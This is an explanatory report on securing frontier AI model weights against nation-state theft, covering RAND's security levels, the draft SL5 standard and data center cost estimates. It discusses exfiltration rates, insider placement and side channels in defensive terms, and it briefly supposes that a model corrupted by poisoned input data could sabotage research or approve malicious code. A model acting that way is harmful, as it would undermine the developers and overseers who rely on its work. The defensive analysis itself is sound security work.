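# The Cost of Securing Frontier AI Model Weights Against Nation-State Attackers

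## What does it mean to secure model weights against a nation-state?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training. A developer runs enormous quantities of text and other data through a large network of simple mathematical operations, adjusting its billions of weights until its outputs improve. The trained weights contain nearly everything the model can do. They are stored in a set of files, and anyone who has those files and enough suitable computers can run the model. For a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, the files are the product of a very large investment, and a rival government has obvious reasons to want them.

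Protecting model weights from ordinary criminals is a familiar job in information security. Protecting them from a major power's intelligence services is much harder and more expensive, and people in AI policy disagree about whether it is worth doing. Strict security costs money and slows the developer's research, which lets rivals catch up sooner, but weak security lets them catch up by stealing. Comparing those losses requires first deciding exactly what the developer is protecting and how strong an attacker "nation-state" refers to.

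### A file that has to stay in use

The size of the file is the number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) times the bits used to store each one. According to OpenAI's documentation, the larger version of *gpt oss*, an open-weight model (one that anybody may download), has 116.8 billion parameters, most of them rounded to about 4.25 bits each, and takes up 60.8 gibibytes. That fits on a cheap memory stick. A model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits each would take up two terabytes. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for the American research organization RAND, put frontier models in the terabyte range and expected them to grow substantially.

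The large size of model weights helps the defender because it makes them slow to copy. Two terabytes can be copied out in under half an hour at ten gigabits per second. Over a link that the defender has throttled to one megabit per second, the same copy takes about six months, and somebody may notice in that time. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a defense meant to lengthen a covert copy from minutes and hours to days and years. But a thief who can first reduce the weights to four-bit precision cuts any of these times to a quarter.

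A thief who steals a copy of the weights avoids the expensive part of building a model, which is training it. Nevo and colleagues cite reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. They estimate that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of a word). Besides computers, the thief needs only the architecture, which is the layout of the network, and may be able to work that out from the structure of the weights.

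The developer also loses all control over how the model is used. A company that sells access to its model can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but it can't do any of this with a copy on someone else's machines. Many of the remaining safeguards are in the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, points out that a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted version. The developer can't take the copy back either. Nevo and colleagues count at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press coverage of a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

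A developer can't simply lock model weights away, because a computer has to read them for every answer the model gives. Copies therefore sit in the memory of specialized chips wherever the developer serves customers, who expect the service to be online all the time. Nevo and colleagues list five settings in which weights need protection: training, research on trained models, the developer's internal use, the public service, and installations that another organization runs on its own premises. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, some developers' weights also still sit on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though the speaker expects that practice to shrink. Most of the difficulty and cost of securing weights come from having to let thousands of machines and many people use them while preventing theft.

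### RAND's classes of attacker and levels of security

Much of the current vocabulary for this problem comes from the RAND report. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts (31 according to their conclusion). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies and six were government information-security specialists; the others were industry security experts, former insiders of AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. From the interviews and published cases, the team listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, in nine groups ranging from software flaws and stolen passwords to bribery, tampered equipment and armed break-in. The team included an attack if they found it in real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that were never made public.

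RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and matches each class with a security level, SL1 to SL5. The budget given for each class is what the attacker spends on a single operation.

| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs; untargeted attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
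| OC2 | Professional hackers taking an opportunity | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operations of leading state institutions | 100 people from several professions, one year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

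The third row includes both crime syndicates and insiders, an awkward pairing because a disgruntled employee has far less money and skill than a syndicate but starts with legitimate access. Nevo and colleagues group them because defending against either takes a comparable investment.

The classes describe operations, not countries. By RAND's definitions, the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 operations for the few targets they care about most. A developer at SL4 would therefore probably withstand a state's routine operations but not its full effort. An OC5 operation has ten times the people and a hundred times the budget of an OC4 operation. Its billion-dollar budget still understates the attacker's resources, because it leaves out what the state already has, such as access built up over decades, tapped communications and legal cover for its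 agents. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes the workforce of such an operation as hackers, social engineers, saboteurs, surveillance and logistics specialists, and human intelligence agents, who can attack several points at once for years.

Spending a billion dollars to steal a model that cost $78 million to train looks like a poor bargain, but the theft is easier to justify if the model can do AI research. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a cross-industry nonprofit called the SL5 Task Force, gives as its main use case a company that is close to fully automating its own AI research. For such a company, the most valuable thing a model does is improve the next model, so a rival who steals it gains research capacity as well as a product. AI Frontiers reports that Nevo takes a similarly narrow view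 of who needs SL5, the top level, and thinks even a national AI project would need it only against a highly capable adversary with an AI project of its own, such as China.

The definition of SL5 is more cautious than those of the lower levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateur attempts, and the definitions keep the word "likely" through SL4, which covers most standard operations by leading cyber powers. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations. The weaker wording reflects disagreement among the people the team interviewed. They largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about details of SL3. On SL4 and SL5, some thought that the SL3 measures would already be enough against every attacker, and others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A cost estimate for SL5 therefore covers measures that some specialists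 consider excessive and others consider futile.

RAND (2024) described its lists of measures as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and offered them for information. Thiergart and colleagues later adopted RAND's term SL5 and its description of the OC5 attacker when they began writing an actual standard, whose first version appeared in March 2026.

RAND's narrow scope affects any cost figure. Nevo and colleagues considered only theft, copying or mimicry of the weights, not sabotage of the model, misuse through the ordinary paid service, or possible government help. They also mostly assumed that the thief is a foreign state working in secret. They note that a company will have a significantly harder time protecting its weights if its own government is willing to use its power against it at home.

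### An attack that only a state can mount

The experts scored each attack for each class of attacker from 1 (up to a 20 percent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 percent). They gave candidate placement, which means getting an agent hired by the target, a 1 for OC1 through OC3, a 3 for OC4 and a 5 for OC5.

A state can find or train someone with the right degrees, help them through the interviews at an AI lab, and wait a year or two while they do good work and earn wider access. A criminal gang that wants money quickly can't do that. Firewalls and software updates don't stop such an agent, whose password is genuine. It helps to investigate people before hiring them, monitor them afterward, and arrange the work so that no single employee can reach the whole weights file. These measures also burden honest staff, and they explain why defending against states costs so much more than defending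 against thieves in general.

Electronic equipment gives off faint electromagnetic signals as it works, and an attacker with the right instruments can sometimes recover data from them. Such side-channel attacks score 1 for OC1 to OC3, 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5. Defending against them brings a different sort of cost, because it involves shielded rooms and equipment that a developer has to plan into a building.

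By the published scores, nine of the 38 attacks are within reach only of states, though the report's text gives the number as eight and its summary as about a dozen. The scores should be read with some caution because they assume a victim with the security of an average technology company, they treat an attack as successful if it merely brings the thief closer to the weights, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks. The experts also disagreed most about the state-level classes, where most operations stay secret. Nevo and colleagues think underestimating the threat is the likelier error, since many of the national-security experts they spoke to said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

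### Weights and algorithmic insights

A developer's algorithmic insights are also worth stealing. These are the techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's later companion to its report on weights, explains that weights are one large digital object that a developer can gather onto a few guarded systems, while insights are scattered through code, documents, chat messages and people's heads. Some of the most valuable insights are tiny, so throttling a network connection does not stop them from leaking. Experts at a RAND workshop observed that an idea as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

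Stolen weights and stolen research insights also differ in what they give the thief. Stolen weights can be used at once, with no further research, but they are a single model that becomes outdated. An insight is useful only if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it, but it then improves every model they train from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival that had learned of it before publication could have made all its own models much more usable. Insights also add up quickly. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms alone halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months.

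Securing a model's weights overlaps with protecting the know-how used to build it. A thief who examines stolen weights can learn some of the methods that produced them, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat the security of the weights as the foundation for protecting insights. A rival can also get at a model's abilities without stealing the weights, by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. Thiergart and colleagues accordingly extend their draft beyond the weights to research software and to the model's inputs and outputs. A company that guards its weights well but its know-how badly should expect a determined state to go after the know-how. How much is worth spending to secure the weights therefore depends partly on what an attacker could get without them.

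### Four kinds of cost

The most obvious cost is the money a developer spends on buildings, special hardware, guards, and machines it has to buy twice because the secure network can't share them.

Securing weights also takes time, and past a certain point more money does not shorten it. Shielded facilities take time to build, and chip makers need years to design new security features into their products. Nevo and colleagues guessed in 2024 that the measures needed against the most capable attackers might take about five years. Thiergart and colleagues built their draft around these slow steps. They hope that a developer who spends money on preparing them early can adopt the full SL5 regime within six months of deciding to, which they call preserving the option.

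The third cost is staff, both the people the security program has to hire and the people it shuts out. In the 2024 study, some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought a cut that large was unnecessary or unworkable.

The last of the four is research slowdown, the fraction by which security reduces a developer's rate of progress, and it is the hardest to measure. Researchers get less done if they have to wait two days for permission to run an experiment, or can't discuss a result with the colleague who would have spotted the error. Among the measures proposed for SL4 and SL5, experts disagreed most about those expected to do significant harm to productivity, collaboration and culture, and their estimates of that harm varied widely.

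Slowdown matters most in a race, where the natural measure is lead time, the number of months a rival needs to match the leader's current capability. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it estimated that the model was three to six months behind the leading ones, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported. This gives only a rough sense of scale, because DeepSeek was judging its own product and the comparison leaves out any models the leaders had not released. Suppose that security slows a developer by 10 percent (a number chosen only for illustration) and that the rival's pace stays the same. After two years the developer has lost 2.4 months of progress, which is 40 percent of a six-month lead and 80 percent of a three-month one.

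## What would the highest security levels require?

The rules staff must follow determine how much a security program slows a developer down. RAND's benchmarks are cumulative, so a developer at SL5 also meets those for SL1 through SL4. Much of SL1 and SL2 is ordinary good practice, such as hardware login keys and prompt software updates. The rules that change how researchers handle a model begin at SL3 and get much stricter above it.

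### From SL3 to SL5 in RAND's benchmarks

At SL3, a developer keeps its weights in a few centrally managed places, and even authorized staff can't open or copy the file directly. They can use a narrow interface that the security team has reviewed, such as one that accepts and returns text, or run any code on a server that lets out very little data, for example 400 kilobytes an hour. They can also work freely in a sealed-off room that no storage device may enter or leave. RAND would admit at most 100 people to the server and 50 to the room, and let 20 make new copies of the weights.

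| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on outgoing data | Some routes only, such as 400 KB an hour from one server | All network connections, enforced in hardware, about 5% of the weights' size a year | All channels out of an isolated network, including discs and paper, 50 GB a month |
| Independent security layers | Two | Four | Eight |
| Protection of weights in use | Reviewed software interfaces | Confidential computing | Isolated network, or sealed devices that can't release the weights |
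| Suppliers | Reputable makers that the developer has reviewed | Audited hardware, approved applications only | The developer itself, or sources that security agencies trust |
| Physical protection | Two locked doors or checkpoints | Guards and digital systems, no phones or laptops nearby | Armed guards, nobody works alone, protection equal to Top Secret/SCI |

At SL4, hardware enforces the most critical limits instead of software. The weights are kept in a physically separate setup, and every network connection out of it runs through equipment that cannot carry more than a fixed amount of data. Simple special-purpose chips handle the traffic and accept only requests for answers from the model or, if necessary, for training. Any change to code that handles the weights must wait at least 24 hours for review, so that an intruder who has taken over several employees' computers can't propose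 and approve a change overnight. People with direct access to the weights go through a reliability program modeled on the one for American nuclear weapons personnel.

The number of independent security layers doubles at each step. A layer counts as independent if it would still keep the attacker out after every other layer had failed. Testers attack each layer separately, and one broken layer counts as a failure of the whole system. The doubling is a response to zero-days, software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. RAND contrasts an attacker who has two zero-days with one who has fifty and can get past both monitoring software and a modest number of layers. If an attacker had an even chance of breaking any given layer, four independent layers would let through one attempt in 16, and eight would let through one in 256. Real layers are rarely that independent, because the same administrators,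 chips and building often support several of them. RAND specifies eight layers but doesn't name them.

Confidential computing, the main new technology at SL4, protects model weights while they are in use. Ordinary encryption protects a file on a disk or as it travels over a network, but a processor normally has to decrypt data before calculating with them, and anyone who controls the machine can then read them from its memory. With confidential computing, the weights arrive encrypted and are decrypted only inside a trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of the processor that the operating system and the machine's administrators can't see into. Only the model's answer leaves this environment. The chip can also send a signed proof of which code it is running, called attestation, so the owner can withhold the decryption key from a machine that somebody has altered.

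For confidential computing, RAND requires the walled-off area to create and keep the key itself, run only audited and signed code, and withstand an attacker who has physical possession of the chip. The versions available for AI chips in 2024 did not meet the last condition. Even so, the experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next strategic step, though they disputed much else about SL4.

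At SL5, the weights are kept either on a network with no outside connection, where information is rarely taken out and only with several people's approval, or inside a sealed device. The device is modeled on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that guards the master keys behind secure websites. That box can perform operations with its key but has no function for releasing it. A version for AI would hold the whole model, answer questions and do limited training, but could not output the weights. RAND considers this far more robust than its other proposals and expects developers to use it for every copy that serves customers, but it knew of no existing device like it.

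Isolating a system does little good if its equipment arrives already compromised. At SL5, software therefore has to come from the developer's own engineers or an extremely reliable source, and hardware from manufacturers that national-security agencies would recommend. Popular machine-learning software would probably fail even the SL4 review because it depends on so much outside code.

SL5 requires the same general standard of protection as Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information, the American label for top-secret material with extra controls on who may see it, but it does not require government accreditation. Staff would inspect devices about once a week for drill holes and swapped cables, and executives would have bodyguards. Engineers could not plug in an outside device, even if that were the only way to end an outage. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and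 that doing so would probably require help from the national-security community.

### What a bandwidth cap does and does not stop

A strict limit on outgoing data would make model weights much slower to steal. Copying a 10-terabyte file (80 trillion bits) in three months takes a steady rate of about 10 megabits per second, which an ordinary home connection can carry. If the only cable out of the building carried 100 kilobits per second, the same theft would take about 25 years, no matter which computers the thief controlled.

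A thief can reduce the amount of data to steal, however, by storing the weights at four bits each or by taking only part of the model. Many models are mixtures of experts, networks divided into parts that handle different inputs, and a quarter of such a model might be dangerous on its own. To allow for tricks that nobody has found yet, RAND recommends treating the file as no more than a tenth of its actual size. The 10-terabyte model then counts as one terabyte. The SL4 cap of 5 percent of the full file a year allows about 127 kilobits per second, so a thief could copy out that terabyte in two years. An OC5 operation can wait that long, but the defender has two years to notice the theft, and the stolen model is two years old by the time the copy is complete.

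Limits on how much data each person can take out are weaker than a limit for the whole building. One of RAND's SL3 suggestions is a quota of one gigabyte a month for each of perhaps 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need about 20 years to remove a one-terabyte model after compressing it from 16 bits per weight to four. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need five months.

Under RAND's SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes of outgoing data a month, stealing an uncompressed 10-terabyte model would take more than 16 years, but stealing a model the size of *gpt oss* could take about six weeks. RAND concedes that the approach may stop working if much smaller models become dangerous.

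A cap also restricts legitimate traffic. At roughly four bytes of text per token, 127 kilobits per second carries about 4,000 tokens a second, enough for 80 AI agents that each write 50 tokens a second. A company with thousands of agents doing research would have to keep most of their output inside the protected zone. This helps explain why the experts argued heatedly about output limits in 2024. Some thought developers could impose them with little effect on legitimate work, while others thought they would severely harm that work without stopping any attackers.

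A bandwidth cap does not stop the theft of small secrets, such as algorithmic insights and cryptographic keys. A 10-kilobyte file crosses a 127-kilobit-per-second link in under a second. If a thief already has an encrypted disc containing the weights, the 256-bit key that decrypts it would cross the same link in about two thousandths of a second.

### The draft SL5 standard

RAND listed measures but did not design a facility around them. Thiergart and colleagues went further by setting out an architecture in version 0.1 of their standard. So far it covers only the steps that take a long time, and the target for having SL5 available is 2028 or 2029. They wrote it as additions to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalog of security controls.

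Additions are needed because the usual standards were written for other kinds of facilities, according to *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a review by the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank. In an ordinary data center, guards and filters watch the traffic going in and out. In a training cluster, the heaviest traffic runs between the AI chips, over links with no point where anyone could inspect it. Long training runs also save checkpoints so that they can resume after a crash. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model that existing standards don't protect adequately.

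Model development, training and the company's internal use of its models would all take place on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to any outside network. It could include several sites, such as a data center and an office in San Francisco, joined by encrypted lines. Traffic on each line would pass through two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product wouldn't expose the traffic.

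Inside that network, the most sensitive models stay in weight enclaves, isolated zones that each occupy a single facility. All work that needs the weights happens there, including training, answering queries and examining a model's internal workings. Researchers can't write and run code interactively in an enclave. They prepare it outside, and it can enter only after it has been tested and cryptographically signed, because the chips won't run unsigned code.

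A main purpose of the design is to let AI models devise and run experiments, and requiring full human review of each one would defeat that purpose. These experiments therefore run on the wider SL5 network, in confined machines with few privileges. Hardware limits how much data can leave each enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest staying under that limit by removing a model's intermediate reasoning and sending only its results.

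Every machine on the SL5 network, including office terminals, must be in a room that meets the relevant parts of ICD 705, the directive American intelligence agencies follow when they build rooms for their most sensitive material. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous shell that muffles sound and blocks radio signals. There are no windows unless safety codes require them, and people enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors. Wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls are forbidden. The racks that process protected weights need a further shield rated at 100 decibels, which lets out one ten-billionth of a signal's power.

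The company's own security chief would certify the rooms. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether that gives the same assurance as government accreditation.

The company assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access up to custody of the weights. All staff fill in a disclosure packet modeled on the U.S. security clearance application, and the company also interviews staff at the top two levels and their references. It repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Sensitive operations on the weights require two authorized people, at least one of them a custodian.

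Only people with fifth-level clearance, the level custodians hold, may enter a shielded room without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. The SL5 network can be accessed only from shielded rooms, so every researcher who uses it needs either that clearance or a custodian as an escort. Unless a later version relaxes the rule, a clearance level designed for a few people would have to cover much of the research staff.

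Accelerators, the specialized chips that do the calculations for AI, need to keep their own cryptographic keys, block access from the computer they are plugged into, encrypt the links between chips and resist tampering. Current products don't meet all of these requirements. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking depend on a trusted environment in the separate main processor, and the makers' security guarantees exclude physical attacks.

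Current chips also don't stop composition attacks, in which an intruder strings together individually permitted operations to carry data out. The chip's built-in software could prevent this by checking the order of operations, as it does in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. A developer could instead fuse the permitted operations into larger blocks and verify each block as a whole, which needs no help from the chip makers but may be more complicated for the developer. The other missing features have to be designed into the chip before manufacture, so a developer can't add them later.

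### Parts with no known solution

An air-gapped developer still has to bring in training data, code and documents, any of which may contain material crafted to corrupt a model. A corrupted model could sabotage research or approve malicious code from inside the air gap. A cap on outgoing data doesn't prevent this, because the harmful material arrives in incoming data. Under the draft, incoming data wait in a physically separate area until automated screening clears them, and people review what the screening flags. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available detection fails against sophisticated attackers and that a full solution would require research breakthroughs. They still require the quarantine, along with investment in better detection.

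The other large gap is training one model across several sites. The chips in a training run exchange updates constantly, but the draft forbids any direct network connection between enclaves, so two data centers could share large updates only by sending encrypted discs back and forth. Thiergart and colleagues say this may make such training infeasible. Their one suggestion, which they call speculative, is a form of reinforcement learning in which the sites synchronize once a day by physical delivery. They included the rule because they doubt whether long-distance links can withstand attacks by a state, even with several encryption devices in a row, and they invite evidence that might change it.

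They are also unsure whether a private company can vet people well enough. It can use only the records that private employers may legally access, and California and Illinois law may restrict monitoring after the vetting. Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, said in the 2025 talk *Security* that the ordinary government clearance process was too slow for the AI industry. A June 2026 presidential memorandum may partly address the problem. According to Just Security, it directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to build partnerships with willing AI companies, and it listed help with personnel vetting.

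The design also does not provide for customers. The SL5 network has no publicly accessible part, and Thiergart listed as an open problem whether a developer at SL5 could keep running models for users at all. RAND's solution was the sealed device that nobody had built. Without it, a company can keep only its internal models at SL5, and any model it sells access to needs copies elsewhere under weaker protection. The design therefore suits a developer that uses its most valuable model for in-house research much better than a company that depends on subscriptions.

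### Is SL5 necessary, and is it possible?

Some of RAND's experts thought SL3 was enough, while others thought nothing would stop an OC5 operation. Public evidence can't easily settle this disagreement, because a successful theft might never come to light. The absence of known thefts at a company with SL3 security would therefore be weak evidence that SL3 is enough.

The pessimists' case is stronger for sabotage and the theft of small secrets than for the theft of weights. RAND's examples of severe breaches include several American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear program, which the Stuxnet malware penetrated using at least four zero-days. But the attackers in Iran had to get a small program in, while a thief of weights has to get terabytes out, and a hardware cap on outbound data makes that much slower. In 2025, Thiergart made the more modest claim that developers could make attacks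 a lot more expensive.

Experts disagree about how many people should have access to the weights partly because they define "access" differently. Those who wanted to limit it to the low tens of people were concerned about how easily a state can recruit or plant an insider. For illustration, if each person with access had an independent 1 percent chance of working for a foreign service, the chance of at least one agent would be 63 percent among 100 people and 18 percent among 20. Under a two-person rule, a thief would need two agents, and the chance of having at least two would be 26 percent among 100 people and under 2 percent among 20.

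As a compromise, RAND proposed restricting what each person can do with the weights, arguing that a well-built interface removes much of the conflict between security and productivity. This is convincing for staff who only need a model's answers, but less so for those who study the weights directly, because the popular software for debugging and interpretability research gives its users full access to the weights.

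Experts agreed more on which measures belonged at each level than on which measures contributed most to security. A developer therefore can't tell from the interviews which expensive measures it could safely drop.

Experiments may help more than interviews. By 2026, according to MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, the task force's staff were building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier developers. Their MATS project list includes testing air gaps, measuring how productive researchers are when working behind them, designing simple custom hardware and developing ways to attack the result. If a small team of hired attackers gets the weights out, the site is too weak, but the team's failure would be little evidence that the site could withstand a thousand people with a billion dollars.

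## How much money would it take?

The most direct published answer comes from *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) by Sella Nevo, the lead researcher on RAND's 2024 report. Nevo proposed that the US government build full-scale SL5 data centers for AI and expected construction to require "tens of billions in funding." The Pentagon or the Department of Energy would lead the work. The government would own the sites, and public-private partnerships would run them, as they run the Energy Department's national laboratories.

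Nevo gave no breakdown or method, so it is unclear whether the figure includes the AI chips. A large data center costs tens of billions of dollars even without special security. If the figure includes the chips, security might account for only a modest part of it, but if it covers security alone, SL5 could double the price of a site. The figure seems more likely to include the chips, because Nevo was describing the construction of whole facilities. Either way, it leaves out much of the program Nevo proposed, including software audits, research on tamper-resistant hardware, better staff screening and quarterly break-in exercises led by American military and intelligence agencies. Nevo did not price any of these.

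Neither of the two documents that define SL5 gives a total cost. RAND (2024) put no price on its security levels and said only that cost and effort "rise significantly" from one level to the next. Thiergart and colleagues did not price any measure in the draft SL5 standard, and the only dollar figure they give is the attacker's budget, up to $1 billion.

That billion is a poor guide to what the defender should spend because it leaves out capability the state has already paid for. RAND cites a 2020 Pentagon budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations, plus $2.6 billion for training. A state can also reuse a hacking tool on many targets, while a developer has to pay for walls and guards at every site it wants to protect.

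RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024 but has since become more optimistic about the technology. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that builders could start today on SL5 sites that only run finished models, using proven technologies such as the data diode, a device that lets data pass in one direction only. A budget for this kind of site therefore need not include the cost of inventing something new. But the sites would have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would not train models, which is what requires the largest campuses. A reliable price would have to come from the detailed design and prototyping that RAND recommends as the next step.

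### What an ordinary site costs

The cost of ordinary data centers is much better known and provides a base for estimating what security might add. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a typical American site with one gigawatt of computing equipment, owned by a large cloud company, costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run. According to theCUBE Research, a technology analysis firm, servers account for about 60 percent of that total, or $5.1 billion, and energy for about 7 percent, or $0.6 billion. The remaining third, about $2.8 billion, pays for the building, networking, land, taxes, maintenance and staff.

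Epoch's model spreads the price of equipment over its working life and adds a return for investors. The resulting annual cost is 24 percent of the purchase price for servers and networking, and 13 percent for buildings, which last longer. At the 24 percent rate, $5.1 billion a year corresponds to about $21 billion worth of servers, so even a site with no unusual security could cost "tens of billions."

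The site's annual cost depends heavily on how long its computing equipment stays useful. It is about $7 billion if the equipment lasts seven years and $13 billion if it lasts three. A developer that misjudges the life of its chips could lose more than it would spend on a fairly expensive security program.

### What security might add

Nobody can measure the premium for SL5 directly because, as Nevo noted in 2025, no SL5 site exists. The price per square foot that governments pay for secure offices would probably underestimate it. Under the draft standard, every duct, pipe and power line that crosses a room's shielded shell has to leave the shell intact. An ordinary secure office has few such crossings, but a gigawatt of chips needs enormous amounts of power and cooling, so this work would probably take up a much larger share of the budget.

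Thiergart and colleagues have also yet to settle some of the expensive choices, such as whether isolating an enclave takes a separate rack, room or building, and whether the racks need the full 100-decibel shielding or something weaker. How many of the intelligence agencies' building rules a developer must follow depends on whether it wants to stop only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage and the theft of algorithmic insights.

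Epoch's figures still allow a rough range, but the percentages below are assumptions, not measurements. In the lower case, security raises all costs except servers and energy by 25 percent. In the higher case, those costs double, and chips with better security features make servers 10 percent more expensive. Both cases add 1,000 security staff at $300,000 each.

| Annual cost of a one-gigawatt site, in billions | Ordinary | Lower case | Higher case |
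|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | $5.1 | $5.1 | $5.6 |
| Energy | $0.6 | $0.6 | $0.6 |
| Building, networking and everything else | $2.8 | $3.5 | $5.6 |
| Extra security staff | none | $0.3 | $0.3 |
| Total | $8.5 | $9.5 | $12.1 |
| Premium for security | none | 12% | 42% |

A thousand extra staff is plausible for one site, because the building rules behind the draft standard require guards to answer an alarm within five minutes wherever protected material is kept outside locked containers. A single guard post takes about five people to fill around the clock. Staff salaries are still the smallest addition in the higher case. The total depends much more on the price of servers. A 10 percent increase in that price adds about as much to the yearly cost as an 18 percent increase in the whole "everything else" row. If chip makers charged heavily for the security features that current products lack,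 the total could easily exceed the higher case.

The table leaves out some costs, such as replacing suppliers. According to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that draws on 21 experts, AI data centers depend on some components made in China, which attackers could tamper with before installation. Much of the cost of moving that production elsewhere would fall on firms other than the developer.

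The table also assumes that a secure site does as much computing as an ordinary one, which is optimistic. Spare machines inside a weight enclave can't be used for ordinary work. If this left an extra tenth of the site idle, the developer would lose about $0.85 billion a year, nearly as much as the whole premium in the lower case.

Interruptions are expensive too. At $8.5 billion a year, a one-gigawatt site costs nearly $1 million an hour, and closing it for a week to look for an intruder would waste about $160 million. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) noted in its 2026 review that the value of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing a breach. A security chief who suspects a break-in but can't prove it has to decide whether the suspicion justifies that loss. SL5 strongly favors closing the site, so a developer that adopts it should budget for some false alarms.

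These sums exclude the cost of slower research, which could be the largest. In her 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart warned that the extreme compartmentalization typical of American government programs would impose "prohibitive productivity costs" on AI companies.

### The premium and the AI building boom

These sums are small next to what the largest technology companies already spend. According to Keel Infra, an investor newsletter, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta rose from about $130 billion in 2022 to $725 billion in 2026. Brookings, an American think tank, reports that some analysts expect the large cloud companies to spend more than a trillion dollars by 2027.

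If Nevo's "tens of billions" means $50 billion, that is about 7 percent of the four companies' spending for 2026. A $10 billion premium on one campus would be 1.4 percent. A 20 percent premium on everything they build would cost close to $150 billion a year, but would make little sense because most of their buildings will never hold weights that a state would spend a billion dollars to steal.

The comparison is less reassuring for a developer that rents its computers. Its budget is much smaller than the data center owner's, and it can't put up shielded walls without the owner's consent. The owner may also have to give up other customers who would have shared the site, and would presumably want compensation.

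### When delay costs more than construction

Suppose a developer builds a $50 billion campus and SL5 adds 20 percent, or $10 billion, to the price. The 20 percent is an assumption from within the range above. If the campus loses its value evenly over five years, as accountants often assume for computing equipment, it loses $10 billion a year, or about $0.83 billion a month, whether or not anybody uses it. If the security work keeps the finished campus idle for 12 months, the delay costs as much as the added construction, and a longer delay costs more.

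The break-even delay is the premium, as a fraction of the campus price, multiplied by the life of the campus in months. At a premium of 20 percent and a life of 60 months, the break-even delay is 12 months, whatever the campus costs.

| Security premium | On a $50 billion campus | Break-even delay, 3-year life | 5-year life | 7-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $2.5 billion | 1.8 months | 3 months | 4.2 months |
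| 10% | $5 billion | 3.6 months | 6 months | 8.4 months |
| 20% | $10 billion | 7.2 months | 12 months | 16.8 months |
| 40% | $20 billion | 14.4 months | 24 months | 33.6 months |

A cheap security program can easily become expensive if it delays the campus's opening. If security adds 5 percent to the campus's cost and the chips last five years, a delay of more than three months costs more than the security measures themselves. Shorter chip lives make delays more expensive, because each idle month uses up a larger share of the campus's value.

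Epoch's model gives a similar monthly figure. Excluding the cost of energy that an idle site wouldn't use, a one-gigawatt data center costs about $7.9 billion a year, or $0.66 billion a month. A $50 billion campus would have a capacity of somewhat more than a gigawatt, so it would cost close to $0.83 billion a month.

All of this assumes that the chips are already in the building. Chips usually account for most of the money, and a developer that knows about a delay early enough can order them later. It then loses a year of income but doesn't pay for a year of aging hardware. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* (2026) gives an idea of the difference. Using a financial model of data centers, it estimates that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life, or more than 5 percent of its total value. Ten such sites,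 totaling a gigawatt, would lose more than $5 billion, or more than $0.4 billion a month. At that rate, it would take a delay of up to two years to match a $10 billion premium.

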